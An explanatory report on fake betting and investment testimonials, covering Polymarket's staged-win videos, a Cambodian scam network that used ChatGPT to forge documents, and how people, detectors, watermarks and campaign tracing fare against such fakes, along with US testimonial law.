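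In 2022 Polymarket settled a case with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of derivatives and prediction markets. It paid $1.4 million and agreed to stop offering its main platform, which runs on cryptocurrency, to Americans. In late 2025 it launched a separate, regulated American app, but the app has only a fraction of the main platform's trading. Americans can still reach the main platform through a virtual private network.

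### Bets on a copy of the site

In one video from January 2026, a college student jumps up as President Trump says "McDonald's". The student appears to have won $100,000 on a bet that Trump would say the word in public that month. Trump didn't say it in public that month, and the clip of him was two months old. The same student appeared to place 145 bets worth almost $410,000 between January and mid-May.

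He and the other creators were using dummy versions of Polymarket's website that the company had built. *Internal videos show how Polymarket trained creators on fake bets* (Angelo, 2026) describes a one-minute lesson that the company shared with dozens of creators. In it, a marketing employee demonstrates a site called "Fakecharts" by entering $1,000 and betting that Trump would acquire Greenland before 2027. "This is fake money," he says, then adds with a faint smirk, "I mean real money, obviously."

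Creators told the Journal that they sent their videos to Polymarket, which asked them to refilm any that were dull or obviously fake. They often earned $2,000 to $3,000 a month. One told Angelo that the rate was $10 per 1,000 views, so those sums would take 200,000 to 300,000 views a month. Polymarket told creators not to reveal that it was paying them, although American law generally requires paid endorsers to disclose the payment. Some also received a list of words to avoid, including "betting" and "gambling".

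About a quarter of the videos used the word "free", often in phrases such as "free money", and many opened with a puzzled question like "Am I missing something?" The creator seemed to have spotted an obvious bargain and invited viewers to check the reasoning. Viewers could follow the argument for the bet but had no reason to suspect that the creator had never placed it.

Razeen Khan, a student who made videos for Polymarket until March, compared them to fast-food commercials, in which the burger looks better than the one in the shop. "You're still going to buy the burger," he said. The comparison fits the website, since customers get much the same screen as in the videos, but not the winnings. On the real platform, more than 50 accounts bet in January that Trump would say "McDonald's", and all of them lost.

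A dummy site also spares the advertiser the expense of real bets on the scale shown in the videos, and the creator does not have to film many losses before getting a spectacular win.

### How the Journal exposed the wins

The reporters started with ten TikTok creators whose videos a marketing contractor had told its staff to promote. They watched every video the ten had posted between December 2025 and mid-May 2026. An eleventh creator deleted their videos before the reporters could review them.

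| What the videos showed | Number | Amount shown |
|---|---|---|
| All videos by the ten creators | 1,133 | |
| Promotion of Polymarket | 1,105 | |
| A creator apparently placing a bet, always on a dummy site | 778 | $1.9 million staked |
| News clips, articles or other media that showed or implied a result | 149 | |
| Such material in a false context, such as an old clip or altered article | 128 | |
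| A win, supported by that false material | 118 | Almost $900,000 won |
| A win on a bet that would really have lost | At least 69 | |

The $1.9 million is the total staked. CBS News' *Polymarket launches probe after Wall Street Journal report alleges deceptive marketing* (2026) mistakenly gives it as the total won, which is more than double the Journal's figure for winnings.

The Journal found more than a dozen differences between the real website and the copies shown in the videos. On one copy, the buttons for a football match involving Northern Ireland read "YES" and "NIR" instead of "YES" and "NO". On another, a price chart listed Polymarket.com as its source, whereas charts on the real site list no source. Some videos briefly showed web addresses that Polymarket's engineers used for testing. One password-protected copy was at poiymarket.com, which looks the same as the real address when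 the first "i" is capitalized. A person familiar with the matter told the Journal that Polymarket had built that site, and it went offline after the reporters asked about it.

These differences show that the creator was not using the real platform and so could not have placed the bet shown. But they are easy to correct once someone points them out, and Polymarket was already rejecting videos with obvious faults.

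The second kind of evidence was the record of real trades. Polymarket's main platform makes its trading data public, so the reporters could build a database of bets without the company's help. They could find the question shown in a video, see how it was settled and work out what the creator's bet would have returned. If every account that backed "yes" on the McDonald's question lost, nobody won $100,000 by betting "yes".

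This check catches only creators who celebrate the wrong result. One of the earliest videos, filmed in Polymarket's New York office in June 2025, shows someone betting $100,000 that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, would say "good afternoon" at a press conference. That bet would have won, so only the fake screen could reveal that the video was staged.

The Journal says that the 118 bets shown as wins would have lost more than $166,000. That is about $2,400 for each of the 69 bets known to be losers, almost exactly the average stake across all 778 videos. The figure is therefore probably the total stake on the losing bets, and leaves out any winnings from the other 49. If so, the ten creators' real results would have been better than the figure suggests, but still far below the $900,000 in the videos.

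The findings cover ten creators the contractor had singled out, so other Polymarket promoters may have behaved differently. Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, has a data partnership with Polymarket, though the reporters used only public data for the analysis.

### From 151 views to millions

Polymarket hired a marketing firm called Virality to get more people to see the staged wins. Virality managed "clippers", often teenagers in Asia, who copied videos and posted them from their own accounts. One creator's video, posted in April, had 151 views on TikTok by mid-May. Most of the copies also got very few views, but one eventually went viral.

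The method resembles the 1,024-address mailing list because failures have little consequence and the public mostly sees the success. Reposting also adds social proof. Someone who sees the same student's win on an account with no visible link to Polymarket may assume people are sharing it because it is remarkable.

The Journal read the contractors' instructions and nearly 20,000 messages from their chat group. The instructions said that posts should seem "personal and organic", and a Virality employee told clippers to remove Polymarket's name from their account names, adding that "not even 'poly' is allowed". In early June, Virality paid clippers only if at least 60% of their audience was in the United States, where Polymarket had agreed not to offer its main platform.

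The analytics company Tubular estimated that the clipping campaign received more than 140 million views on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. That total does not measure how many people saw a staged win, because clippers also shared footage of livestreamers talking about Polymarket. The most prominent was Adin Ross, who has millions of followers and, according to the Journal's source, a multimillion-dollar deal with the company. Polymarket paid to promote at least 19 clips about using inside information or manipulating a market. The company told the Journal that it prohibits trading on stolen information or illegal tips. Nobody has published figures on how many viewers then opened an account.

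When the Journal asked for comment, Polymarket said it was "constantly evaluating ways to improve" how it earns trust and would audit its active promotional content. Creators began adding "@polymarket partner" to their profiles. TikTok said it had already restricted some of the accounts for breaking its rules. YouTube said creators and brands must obey the law and that it may act if they don't. Meta said it requires creators to disclose payments but could not confirm a violation because it had not independently verified that Polymarket had paid them.

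Meta's answer points to a real obstacle, which is that a social media company does not see payments made through other services. According to Politico's reporting, which Angelo cites, Polymarket's chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber, sent influencers at least $350,000 through PayPal. A video of a student looking at a phone gives the company little reason to ask about such payments.

### The CFTC inquiry and the lawsuits

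On 23 June, three days after the Journal published its investigation, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Polymarket allegedly faked trades* that lawyers saw grounds for federal action but doubted it would follow. Steven Lofchie, a securities lawyer, thought the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces advertising law, might have an easier case than the CFTC. Daniel Wallach, a gambling lawyer, was sceptical that the CFTC would impose real consequences, since it had lost about a quarter of its staff and had only one of its five commissioner seats filled. He expected lawsuits from bettors instead. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, invests in Polymarket through a venture capital firm and is a paid adviser to its rival Kalshi. The White House told the Journal that there were no conflicts of interest.

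Two days later, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wrote to the CFTC's chairman. In their *Letter to Chairman Selig* (2026), published by Curtis's office, they asked whether the agency was investigating and what it had done since 2022 to stop Polymarket from seeking American customers through its offshore platform. They also asked whether a prediction market may lawfully advertise with fake trades or simulated websites "without clear and conspicuous disclosure", and set a deadline of 10 July.

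As the football World Cup approached, some of the creators switched from the offshore platform to filming bets on what looked like the regulated American app. The Journal found that these trades were simulated too. The real app labelled its markets "26 World Cup", while the copy used "2026 FIFA World Cup". Polymarket could not defend these videos as advertising for a foreign product that Americans happened to see.

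On 26 June, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that the CFTC was investigating Polymarket. According to The Defiant's *CFTC Expands Polymarket Probe to Staged Trades and Fake Wins*, Bloomberg's source said the inquiry covered the company's social media activity, including staged trades and fake wins. The agency had not publicly confirmed this. Legal Sports Report's *Reports* points out that an investigation is not an enforcement action. The Journal notes that the CFTC has previously taken action against companies that used simulated trades in their marketing and made unrealistic profit claims.

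The National Association of Consumer Advocates, a group of American lawyers and consumer campaigners, filed the first lawsuit the same day in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. Its *NACA v. Polymarket complaint* (2026) names five companies, along with Modabber and Polymarket's founder and chief executive, Shayne Coplan. The association alleges a campaign that draws college-age people into gambling "while obscuring how likely bettors are to lose" (quoted in Front Office Sports, 2026). It also argues that the American app and the international platform operate as a single enterprise, which would make it harder for one part of the business to deny responsibility for the other's advertising.

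A resident of the District then filed a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in a similar position. *Class Action Follows NACA’s Polymarket Influencer Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes the central allegation as being that bets were staged on fake copies of the site. The case has since moved to federal court. According to Law360's *Polymarket Accused Of Using Fake Wins To Woo US Users*, the plaintiff alleges that Polymarket used the videos to get around its earlier settlement.

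Massachusetts and Kentucky have added consumer protection claims to allegations of unlawful gambling in recent actions against prediction markets and other gambling companies, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Expanding Role of Consumer Protection Laws in Prediction Markets Litigation*. Polymarket and Kalshi argue that state gambling law does not apply to their contracts because they are federally regulated derivatives. A claim that an advertisement deceived people may depend less than a gambling claim on whether the product counts as a bet.

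In October, the New York Post reported that Polymarket had dismissed Modabber after an internal investigation. *Polymarket fires chief marketing officer amid promotional practices investigation* (Evans, 2026) treats the dismissal as fact, while *New York Post Reports Polymarket Dismissed Marketing Chief* (EconoTimes, 2026) stresses that the company had not confirmed it. The Post's sources linked the dismissal to directors' worries about the company's image before a possible stock market listing. They also said Coplan at first opposed it and threatened to fire lawyers who supported it.

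Prediction News' *Polymarket fires CMO Modabber after internal probe into staged marketing materials* (2026) cites the Post's report that investigators found Modabber had created a fake web page with staged profits and run unauthorised promotions. Other evidence suggests that the practice went well beyond one executive. A marketing employee taught creators to use the dummy site, somebody filmed a fake bet in the company's office, and the company reviewed the finished videos. This evidence does not prove who authorised the campaign. According to EconoTimes, the Post reported that the CFTC inquiry was still open and that nobody had established wrongdoing.

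### The Cambodian network's trading screens

Polymarket could build dummy sites because it had engineers and a real site to copy. A criminal group may have neither, so AI-made win screenshots seem most useful to such groups. The clearest documented example is the network around Poipet, Cambodia. OpenAI described the network's invented investment experts and casino staff in July 2026.

OpenAI began its investigation after a tip from WhatsApp. It found a network using ChatGPT to run several scams at once and to move targets between them. A dating profile could lead to a conversation about cryptocurrency or gold trading. Other members posed as police and demanded fines for serious crimes that the target had supposedly committed. The network used the models to write and translate messages, create social media posts and research material for its dating profiles.

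It also used them to make images. OpenAI lists forged passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations and gambling platform interfaces among them, and its account reproduces a fake cryptocurrency trading screen and an advertisement for a bogus investment. The images were useful at different points in a scam. An advertisement promises strangers a profit, a gambling screen can show a prize waiting to be collected, and a purchase confirmation can persuade someone that their money has bought real shares.

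Only some of these would count as social proof. A trading screen that shows another customer's gains is a fake win in the same sense as a Polymarket video, while one that shows the target's own balance works more like a forged bank statement. OpenAI does not say which kind the published screen was, who received it or whether anyone paid after seeing it. It also doesn't say whether ChatGPT drew that screen as a picture or wrote code for a page that the scammer displayed, although it describes the gambling screens as images.

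After telling a target to make a deposit, unlock a reward or pay a fictitious fine, the scammers asked for a screenshot of the transfer as proof of payment. Although they were forging confirmations themselves, they evidently still found other people's screenshots useful, at least as a quick sign that money was on its way.

Many of the network's other requests were for ordinary office work. Members drafted internal announcements and kept records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions. They also made images advertising "chatter" jobs in Poipet that came with flights, meals and work permits. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, which fits reports that gangs in the region lure workers with false job offers and then hold them in debt. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular person.

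OpenAI judged from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this, and the total loss is unknown. The company banned the accounts and shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities.

### What AI adds to a copied page

Early image generators tended to garble text, so they struggled with a screen full of prices. Newer ones produce legible text, which is most of what a screenshot needs to be convincing on a small phone. Nobody appears to have published a proper test of how faithfully they reproduce a particular bookmaker's slip or a broker's account page. Confirmed examples of AI-made betting slips in circulation are also hard to find, and OpenAI's list does not include one.

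A fake slip from a well-known bookmaker must match a design that thousands of customers know, down to the wording of its buttons. Even Polymarket's copies of its own site did not match the original that closely. The fake trading platforms in the Morocoin case had no genuine version, so any clean, plausible screen would do. AI-made images are therefore likely to be most convincing in schemes that are outright theft, where customers have nothing to compare them with.

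Generative AI saves little on a single picture, because someone can instead photograph the screen of a demo account, a practice account with pretend money that many brokers offer. The photograph and the broker's screen would be real, and only the money would be false. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that criminals can buy a copy of a whole platform cheaply. Unlike a still image, a working copy responds to taps, so a creator can film an entire bet in one take while the figures update by themselves.

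AI has a clearer advantage when a small group needs many kinds of document. The people in Poipet used one service to produce passports, legal notices, share confirmations, gambling screens and job advertisements, as well as the conversations around them. People forged all of these before AI, but making them all took several skills or suppliers. OpenAI found the same saving of labour in most of the scams it disrupted in 2025. That saving matters more to a gang that switches between schemes than to a firm like Polymarket, which needed many fakes of one kind.

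AI could also remove the repetition that helps investigators. The reporters could recognise Polymarket's dummy sites in hundreds of videos partly because the copies contained the same mistakes, and the FriendlyDealer app pages were similarly recognisable because they reused the same reviews. If a scammer generates a new image for each target, an error in one may not appear in the next, which makes it harder to link the images to the same source. This effect is plausible, but OpenAI's account includes no evidence that the network varied its images to avoid detection.

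An AI-generated screenshot may show a stake, a price and a payout that do not fit together, because an image generator can produce a believable number in each place without calculating any of them. A dummy site avoids this by calculating the payout automatically, though anyone who knows the correct payout can also fix a generated picture.

### Checking a claimed win

The safest checks rely on facts outside the picture. A viewer can first check whether the event happened on the date shown, a test the old clip of Trump would have failed. The payout should also match the price. A winning prediction market contract bought at 25 cents returns four times the stake, before any fees, so a claim that a $1,000 bet at that price paid $9,000 is false. For shares, a viewer can compare the claimed price with the day's price range, a check that exposed the impossible Viatris trade in the OPCOPRO group.

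A claimed win is easier to verify on a prediction market with public records, because the winner can link to the account that placed the bet. The account's page should show a bet of the claimed size, on the claimed side, placed before the result was known. A screenshot alone is weaker evidence than this link. Most bookmakers and brokers keep customers' accounts private, so a stranger can check the match result or share price but not whether the person pictured placed the bet or trade. A fake screenshot that uses a real result and the correct odds will pass the checks a stranger can make.

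Even a verified win may reveal little about the person who shows it. Suppose a seller opens two accounts and, when a market is evenly balanced, spends $10,000 on "yes" from one and $10,000 on "no" from the other, at 50 cents a contract. One account ends with $20,000 and the other with nothing, so the seller breaks even before fees. The seller can then post a link to the winning account, whose win anyone can verify in the public record. Tipsters have long used a similar trick, giving opposite advice to different customers.

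## How fake testimonials and win images are detected

Someone who doubts a win screenshot can look up the match result or share price. Companies that carry ads have to judge millions of images and videos, and they rarely know who is speaking in a testimonial or whether a bet took place. They can look for signs of AI generation in the content, check any record of where the file came from, or look for links between the accounts and websites that spread it.

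### How well people spot AI-made content

In March 2026 Which? tested a representative sample of 514 British adults on two real videos and two deepfakes from social media. Each person watched three of the four and judged which were real. Seventy per cent made at least one mistake, compared with the 87.5% expected from random guessing. Twenty-one per cent got only one clip right and 8% got none. The figures imply that participants judged about 64% of the clips correctly, against 50% for guessing.

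Both fakes led to phishing websites, which collect personal and payment details. The most convincing fake, according to Which? (2026), was a video that used the branding of the pharmacy chain Boots. The researchers recognised it as fake mainly because it had not come from the chain's verified page.

Four clips are too few to show how well people recognise deepfakes in general. In a larger test, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fully AI-made ones, which showed one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer.

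Volunteers' ability to spot AI-generated video varied widely by generator. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, a model anyone can download, made by animating a frame of real video. They also labeled 24.0% of real clips as fake, about the same rate as for the LTX clips. A scammer could animate a photograph in the same way to fake a testimonial from a satisfied customer.

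The volunteers also saw clips in which software had altered a real speaker's mouth, as in the Quantum AI ads. They caught 82.6% of the clips made with the lip-sync tool Diff2Lip and 45.3% of those made with another, LatentSync. An ad might be easier to judge because it has sound and usually lasts longer than five seconds, but nobody has told its viewers to look for a fake.

People also reject genuine evidence. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people the kind of photographs customers send in disputes and AI-made counterparts. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. They wrongly called real receipts and lists fake 51.3% of the time. Telling people to suspect every betting slip would therefore make them reject more real slips as well as more fakes, without making them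 better at telling the two apart.

Written testimonials give readers even fewer clues about whether they are real. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, people could not tell AI-written product reviews from real ones. They tended to doubt positive reviews and were especially likely to misjudge fake negative ones.

### How classifiers judge content

Developers train a classifier on labelled real and AI-made examples to find features that separate the two, such as irregular textures or unnatural changes between video frames. The classifier scores each new image or video, and the operator flags everything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine material, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

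Researchers often report AUC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. AUC does not depend on the threshold. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. One scored 94.3% on a 2025 collection of face swaps and similar alterations but 49.8% on the fully generated videos in DF26, where the best of the nine scored 69.7%. When the researchers retrained one detector on newer videos, using a different generator for each of three versions, only one version clearly improved across the full range of generators.

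Detectors and people evidently respond to different signs. Detectors did better than people on LTX's animated frames, where the three best scored between 79.5% and 83.8%. But one detector scored only 20.5% on Grok's clips and gave them lower fake scores than real footage, although people caught most of them.

Deepfake detectors that score well in the laboratory often do worse on material that circulates online. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a detector that scored about 99% on controlled collections and about 80% on a collection of deepfakes from the internet. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) points to shortcuts as one cause. For example, if all the real videos in a collection came from one website, a detector could learn to recognise that website's video compression and score well without learning anything about deepfakes.

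In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) reported results for a detector made by their own company, BitMind. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of real items, the detector caught 99.9% of the fakes in a standard collection of generated images. At this threshold, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos among items shared on social media in 2024. At its usual threshold, it caught 58% of the fake videos but wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones.

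The company also tested its detector on new fakes from June and July 2026, more than two months after training ended. At the usual threshold, the detector caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. The test included no genuine material, so it did not measure false alarms. The detector did worse on pictures in which AI had filled in only one area, catching roughly half of the fakes from several such tools. Changing only the payout on a real betting slip is an edit of this kind.

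Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and found that audio-only recordings had consistently been harder to identify with certainty. Experts could not always reach a conclusion with their tools, and a skilled human impersonator, rather than AI, might have made the recording. With a lip-synced video, a checker can at least look for the original footage.

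Specialists sometimes disagree about whether a video is fake. Which? sent eight fake videos to Kingston University's deepfake detection team, whose tools conclusively identified only three as fake. A second expert had time to analyse three of the videos that the Kingston team had identified as real, and judged all three fake.

### Screenshots, receipts and bank statements

Most research on AI-made images has dealt with faces and scenes, while a fake win image usually consists of text and numbers. For *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 false images in formats people treat as evidence, including receipts, app screens and dashboards, and compared them with 450 real images.

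| Who or what judged the images | AI-made images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% |
| Sightengine, a commercial detector | 54.6% | 5.6% |
| AI or Not, a commercial detector | 53.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, a general AI model | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4, a general AI model | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| People, by majority vote | 63.0% | 27.0% |

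Hive did best, but its 0.9% false alarm rate represents only four of the 450 real images, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. Hive caught 76% of the fake charts and dashboards, the format closest to a trading screen, while the other two commercial detectors caught 49% and 46%.

Text seems to make fake images harder to detect. For *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) assembled 20,000 images in 28 languages, half of them real and most of them screenshots. None of the 17 detectors and general AI models they tested judged more than 80% correctly. One detector, FreqNet, caught about 90% of GPT Image 2's pictures of ordinary scenes, but only 27% of text-heavy fakes. Many detectors look for faint irregularities in fine detail, which the sharp edges of small letters can mask.

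Ordinary handling makes detection less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues compressed the images, as many websites do to uploads, a detector called DFFreq classified all of them as real. When they added random specks instead, it classified almost all of them as fake. A scammer who knows nothing about detectors may therefore evade one just by posting an image to a site that compresses it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often generators reproduced the names, amounts and percentages specified in a prompt. Text-recognition software found 70% of these details in GPT Image 2's pictures and 42% in Qwen-Image-2's. The software may have misread some, but a forged slip could still contain wrong figures even if its layout looks right. The generator with the most accurate text was also the hardest to detect. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators' safety, includes a GPT Image 2 picture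 of a trading app that blocks a withdrawal until the customer pays a clearance fee. The picture is a researchers' example, not evidence that scammers use such images, but the fee demand resembles the final stage of the fake platforms in earlier cases.

Forgers can also edit a genuine document. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave AI agents a tool that edits text in a PDF while keeping the original fonts and layout. The agents put fictitious applicants' names, addresses and account numbers on 47 real bank statements, payslips and tax forms, producing 134 forged files. Three people experienced in reviewing loan applications then made 132 judgements without knowing the documents had been altered.

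Only 14 of those judgements (10.6%) cited real evidence of forgery, in each case mismatched identifying numbers, such as two versions of the same account number. Editing had introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers had left them in. Reviewers reported no mismatched numbers in 31 files where the researchers could find no contradiction. They did complain that some savings statements looked cropped or edited, but the genuine statements had the same features.

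Three reviewers are too few to represent their profession, and the test included no untouched documents, so it does not show how often they would have accused honest applicants. Ren and colleagues also left every balance unchanged, but someone faking a win would change the amounts and might leave sums that do not add up. The result still suggests where to look for signs of forgery. Loan reviewers can compare one document with another, while a viewer who sees a single payout screenshot has much less to compare.

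### A good detector among 10 million ads

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fraudulent ads are rare. In an invented example, 1% of 10 million ads carry fraudulent testimonials. The detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which gives 95,000 correct flags and 198,000 false alarms.

| | Ads with fraudulent testimonials | Other ads | All ads |
|---|---|---|---|
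| Total | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95,000 | 198,000 | 293,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,702,000 | 9,707,000 |

The detector flags 293,000 ads, of which 95,000, or about 32%, are fraudulent. Legitimate ads outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of them produces about twice as many false flags as correct ones. If only 0.1% of all ads were fraudulent, fewer than 5% of the ads flagged by the same detector would be fraudulent.

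Catching more fraud would barely improve that 32%. If a detector missed nothing but still wrongly flagged 2% of non-fraudulent items, only 34% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise the figure to 83%, even if the detector still missed 5% of the frauds. A test that reports only how many fakes a detector catches is therefore of little help to a company deciding whether to remove ads automatically.

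Actual detectors may do worse. If every fraudulent testimonial in the example were an AI-made video, none of the other ads were, and BitMind's detector performed as it did on the social media videos, it would flag about 23,600 fraudulent ads and 99,000 others at a 1% false alarm rate. About 19% of its flags would be correct, and it would miss about three-quarters of the fraudulent ads.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes examined the 293,000 flagged ads, it would flag 90,250 fraudulent ads and only 3,960 others, so almost 96% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two similar programs are unlikely to be that independent. Tan and colleagues found that four general AI models tended to make the same mistakes, whereas people's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models'.

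Human reviewers would still need more than the picture. In Yang and colleagues' test, people caught 63% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 27% of the real images. If reviewers did equally well on the 293,000 flagged ads, they would leave the flag on about 60,000 fraudulent ads and 53,000 others, and clear 35,000 fraudulent ones. They would have better evidence if they could ask the advertiser for a customer's name or a trading record.

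### Provenance data and watermarks

A reliable record of how a file was made would remove the need to guess. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for such records, called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program that follows the standard calculates a short digital fingerprint of the file, adds information about its creation and any edits, and signs the result with a secret key. Other software can then check the signature and recalculate the fingerprint, which won't match if someone has changed the file without recording the change.

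These records are easy to lose, and a scammer can remove one by accident. A screenshot is a new file with none of the original's history. A website may also discard the record when it shrinks or converts an upload. The resulting file has no broken signature to arouse suspicion, and it looks like the many genuine pictures that never had a record.

Google's SynthID system watermarks images and videos made by Google's models with small changes that people cannot see but Google's detection software can recognise. The watermark can survive a screenshot, which copies the altered picture, but heavy compression, cropping or editing can weaken it. SynthID identifies only content from tools that add its watermark, so a scammer can avoid it by choosing another tool, or by running an open-weight model on their own computer and switching off any watermarking step.

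Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that watermarks helped to identify AI in 36 of 112 Full Fact articles published between January 2025 and March 2026, and called watermarks the strongest evidence of artificial origin. In 13 of those 36 cases, only SynthID's detector could find the watermark. Glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, appeared in 68 of the 112. The articles mostly concerned politics, and Full Fact chooses which claims to check, so these proportions may not apply to betting or investment ads.

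Google gives its advanced detection tools to selected fact-checkers and researchers, and OpenAI began a similar watermarking programme in 2026. A watermark could expose some GPT Image 2 forgeries that ordinary classifiers miss, if the checker has access to the right detector. Viewers mostly depend on a platform to detect the watermark and display a label. None of the videos that Which? found on Meta's platforms had an AI label.

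Valid provenance credentials do not show that a filmed bet was real. If the students who filmed bets on Polymarket's dummy site had used phones that sign recordings, their videos would have carried genuine credentials. Those credentials would show that a camera had recorded the screen and that nobody had altered the video, but the bet on the screen would still be fake. A photograph of a demo account can likewise have an intact provenance record.

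### Why "AI-made" does not mean "fraudulent"

Watermarks and most classifiers are used to detect whether AI made something, but a customer needs to know whether the claim is true. Yang and colleagues point out that AI-made images can be accurate and real images can contain lies. They treated every synthetic image in their test as untrustworthy to keep the task simple, but an advertising company that did the same would wrongly reject many lawful ads.

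In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 2,012 British adults, about half said they had seen AI-generated actors in ads. While 45% accepted their use for humour and 30% for explaining a service, only 7% accepted it for promoting financial claims, and 78% said they would trust a brand less for using them. Public dislike may give a company a reason to avoid AI actors, but it doesn't make an accurate ad fraudulent. A real customer may also use AI to translate a sincere testimonial or tidy its grammar.

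Many misleading testimonials involve no AI, such as those from the students Polymarket paid. Someone who has received five correct tips in a row from a mass mailing may even give a sincere testimonial, and no test of the video could expose the trick.

The mismatch between AI-made and fraudulent ads would matter even if a detector recognised AI perfectly. If half of the 100,000 fraudulent ads in the earlier example used AI-made people, and so did 20% of the other 9.9 million, a perfect AI detector would flag 50,000 fraudulent ads and 1.98 million others. Only about 2.5% of the ads it flagged would be fraudulent, and it would miss half the fraud. These shares are invented, and nobody has published reliable figures for either, but the problem would remain under many other assumptions.

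### How scam campaigns give themselves away

Investigators can look at how ads spread instead of trying to determine whether AI made them. Scammers save money by reusing web pages, accounts and video storage, and Unit 42 used this repetition to trace the Quantum AI campaign in 2024.

Researchers investigating the Quantum AI scam started with a few videos that their own deepfake detector had found. Most of the videos came from a single web domain, so they searched for other pages that loaded videos from it and mentioned Quantum AI, and found dozens more scam pages. They turned recurring text and file names into search patterns to find still more. Then they looked at what else the video hosts contained and found campaigns in other languages that never mentioned Quantum AI.

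Some shared features are of little use as evidence. Unit 42 found that 86.7% of the campaigns' domains used the same popular content delivery network, a service that stores copies of websites around the world, but a great many honest sites use such services too. A shared small video host that seems to serve only scams is much stronger evidence.

The rarer a sign of fraud is among honest ads, the more reliable it is. Suppose that, among the same 10 million ads, 60% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the others lead to a website less than a month old. A search for new websites would flag 60,000 fraudulent ads and 495,000 others, many of them from new businesses, so only 11% of its flags would be correct. Now suppose that 30% of the fraudulent ads but only one in 10,000 of the others load a video from a known scam host. A search for those videos would flag 30,000 fraudulent ads and 990 others,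 so 97% of its flags would be correct.

Clusters of account creation or review dates can also suggest fabrication. One new account means little, but most of the fake football fan accounts in the Bet Bot operation had joined X in one of two months, and 64 of the 69 reviews on a Quantum AI page had appeared on the same day. Investigators can compare such clusters with the usual rate of new accounts or reviews, while allowing for innocent causes such as a publicity campaign that brings in many customers at once.

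Synchronised posts can also reveal a common operator. Suppose two unrelated tipsters each post ten times a day, at random moments during the same 16 hours. They would post within the same minute only about once every ten days. If they do so ten times a day, a person or program is probably coordinating them. Real tipsters react to the same goals and team news, so their posts can coincide without coordination. Identical wording at identical times is therefore stronger evidence than timing alone. This combination exposed the 12 X accounts in Entain's study, and it would have done so whether a person or an AI model had written the tips.

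These methods work best against large campaigns, and usually only after some ads have reached the public. Scammers can also adapt. From May 2024, the people behind Quantum AI began changing video hosts more often, and some used website builders to make pages that hosted the videos directly, which a search for shared hosts would miss. A platform can see when its own accounts posted but may know nothing about the same group's activity on WhatsApp or Telegram. Tracing a campaign also requires a starting point, which for Unit 42 was a set of videos that a classifier had flagged.

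## The law on fake testimonials in advertising

Consumer law mostly depends on whether the customer exists and the story is true, while detectors look for signs that AI made the picture or video. A seller who makes up a happy customer breaks the law in the United States, Britain and the European Union, whether the portrait came from an image generator or a stock library. Some newer laws also require advertisers to label AI-made people, even in honest ads.

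### What the American rule bans

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024. Under the rule, a review is a customer's evaluation, even just a star rating, on a page set up to collect evaluations. A testimonial is an advertising message that people are likely to take for a customer's own experience.

No business may write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the customer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. A testimonial with a generated face and an invented name misrepresents whether the customer exists. The students in Polymarket's videos were real, so a case against the videos under this rule would have to be based on the students' supposed winnings.

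The rule also bars businesses from buying reviews on condition that they are positive, letting managers pose as ordinary customers, or presenting a site they control as an independent reviewer. It prohibits anyone from buying followers, likes or views that they know or should know are fake, if those numbers misrepresent a person's or business's importance for a commercial purpose. A seller who bought 50,000 fake followers for an invented tipster could break this part of the rule before the tipster recommended any bets.

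The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) confirms that the rule covers AI-generated reviews. The FTC had first proposed to ban any testimonial by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this would catch satire, and the FTC recognized that it might also outlaw virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that some brands use on social media. It reworded the ban to cover only material misrepresentations. A firm may therefore use an AI-made presenter in its ads, but may not pass the presenter off as a customer. It may also hire an actor to speak for a real customer, and an obviously fictional scene does not count as a testimonial.

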